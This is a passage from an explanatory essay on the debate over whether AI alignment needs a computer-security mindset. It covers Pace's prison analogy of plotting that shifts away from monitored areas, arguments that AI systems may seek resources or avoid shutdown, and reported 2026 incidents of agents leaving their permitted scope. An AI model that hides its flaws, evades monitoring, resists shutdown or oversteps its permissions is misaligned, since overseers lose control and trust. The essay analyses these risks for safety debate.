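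Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* replied that this holds only while nothing is working against you. Unlike a badly built bridge, which just falls down, a badly built AI might look for the weak points in its own design and hide them until it could bring down every other bridge as well. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, had said that only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms to a system's objective when it misbehaved. Pace thought that this kind of repair works if the bad behaviour is an accident, but comes too late against an adversary, because by the time someone notices a break-in, the intruder is already inside.

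Pace used a prison to show why understanding a system better may not make it more secure. The staff get prisoners to work in various offices. If the staff start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish plotting. The work improves, but prisoners who were digging a tunnel in block 17 now dig it in block 18. Developers can already see all of a model's weights, but Pace thought that harmful reasoning might move to any levels where they still can't follow it.

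The prison makes Pace's point well, but it assumes prisoners who already want to escape. Shah's reply concentrated on that assumption. He listed several ways in which powerful hostile optimization might never arise:

- People might agree not to build the most powerful systems.
- Capable AI systems might turn out not to have definite goals, much as humans don't.
- People might become more capable alongside their AI systems, so that no system is ever far ahead of them.
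- Developers might align systems slightly more capable than themselves, then use those to align the next ones.

Shah argued that, because security is so difficult, it is better to aim for one of these than to defend against a superintelligence. He accepted that some security-like thinking would still be necessary. For example, a detector meant to catch misaligned systems early would need a very low failure rate, because a single system missed by chance could become an adversary. He also said he would be much less optimistic if he expected AI to improve in a sudden jump.

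A reply on Yudkowsky's behalf said that he too wants to avoid building an adversary, which is the purpose of the Omni Test. Unlike Shah, he thinks this is extremely difficult and needs a design that stays safe even if progress suddenly speeds up. Shah agreed that such a design would be better, other things being equal, but thought it would take much more time. He hoped that failures short of a catastrophe would show developers what they had overlooked.

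The commenter on Arbital had made a similar point. He argued that some flaws in existing alignment proposals made them unusable, for instance by making AI systems 100 times as expensive, while others looked bad only to someone with the security mindset. Time spent on the second kind was taken from the first, so developers risked failure either way. He preferred to find an approach that could work at all and become stricter later, and guessed that this would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography too. WEP illustrates the risk of working in that order, since specialists broke it only after the cards were on sale.

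### Does the worry depend on the mindset?

Some people who share Yudkowsky's concern think he puts too much weight on the mindset. One of them argued that the case for worrying about alignment stands without it:

1. Programmers can't write explicit rules for tasks as general as using language, so powerful AI systems will fill in the gaps in their instructions themselves.
2. For almost any task, some actions that people would hate are useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off.
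3. Nobody can state precisely what people want without relying on common sense, and a strong search will exploit whatever the statement leaves out.
4. A system may understand what people want without caring about it.

If someone will build a superintelligence and it will arrive suddenly, that explains why developers should adopt the security mindset. But the habit of looking for failures can't show that either claim is true. A security specialist can worry that somebody will read the password file, but she needs a separate reason to believe in mind-readers before she worries about one.

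This is the clearest account of how the parts fit together, and it changes what critics have to answer. Showing that neural networks are unlike operating systems weakens the analogy but is not evidence against the four claims. A critic could also accept every lesson of computer security and still reject the claim about unwanted actions.

Another critic distrusted the incentives of security specialists. They look foolish for years if they dismiss an attack that later happens, but people forget their warnings about attacks that never do. Careful people therefore list everything that could go wrong, and their readers see much more evidence of danger than of safety. Herley made nearly the same complaint about password rules. The complaint is a reason to ask for evidence about each warning, but it doesn't show that any particular one is false.

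### What 2025 and 2026 added

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Among other kinds of engineering, they compare alignment with space flight and with computer security, where attackers seek out the unusual cases that a program's writers overlooked. Adler explains in a review of the same title that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft enters its atmosphere, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to foresee something.

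Comparing AI alignment to a space probe illustrates only how hard it is to get something right the first time, because a probe has no enemy and nothing inside it is searching for loopholes. The comparison with computer security adds the claim that something will find the rare case in which the system fails.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have an interest in the answer, since they were replying to critics who said their work would destroy the world. But their complaint is fair when applied to the comparisons, which can show what might go wrong but not how likely it is. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that the book's concern has "real force" but argues that developers don't need an AI whose long-term goals would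 be safe to pursue with unlimited power, especially if its abilities are intermediate and its job is to help with safety research. That amounts to rejecting the Omni Test as a requirement. Pope had made a related point about people, that enough pain or hunger could make anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that nobody has good values.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test acted outside the scope their developers had permitted. Yudkowsky's side can argue that the unwanted search is no longer hypothetical. In 2023, Pope could point out that ChatGPT misbehaved when users tricked it but didn't steer ordinary conversations towards breaking its rules. That point is less reassuring when an agent leaves its permitted scope without any outsider tricking it.

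Pope's side can answer that an agent that oversteps while pursuing an assigned task needn't have hostile goals of its own, and that the obvious remedies are least privilege and complete mediation. Both principles are decades old and require no theory of superintelligence. These incidents are also the kind of failure Shah had hoped for, which people could notice and learn from. But everyone is arguing from detected incidents, so nobody can tell from them how often agents have overstepped unnoticed.

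In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before the training of the most capable new models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. It is close to the safety story that Coral told Amber to write down, and, as Arbital wanted, it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a design is safe.

A sceptic of the analogy can still accept the proposal. Engineers also write such arguments for systems that face no intelligent opponent, so asking for one doesn't imply that the model will be an adversary. Before training, however, there is no model to examine, so the developer has to rely on smaller models, predictions about how the new one will differ, and safeguards to contain it if those predictions are wrong. Yudkowsky would object to any step that assumes the new model can't do something because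 the smaller ones couldn't. Pope would expect good behaviour to carry over from the smaller models more often than Yudkowsky does. A developer could write down that expectation before training and later check it against the finished model.
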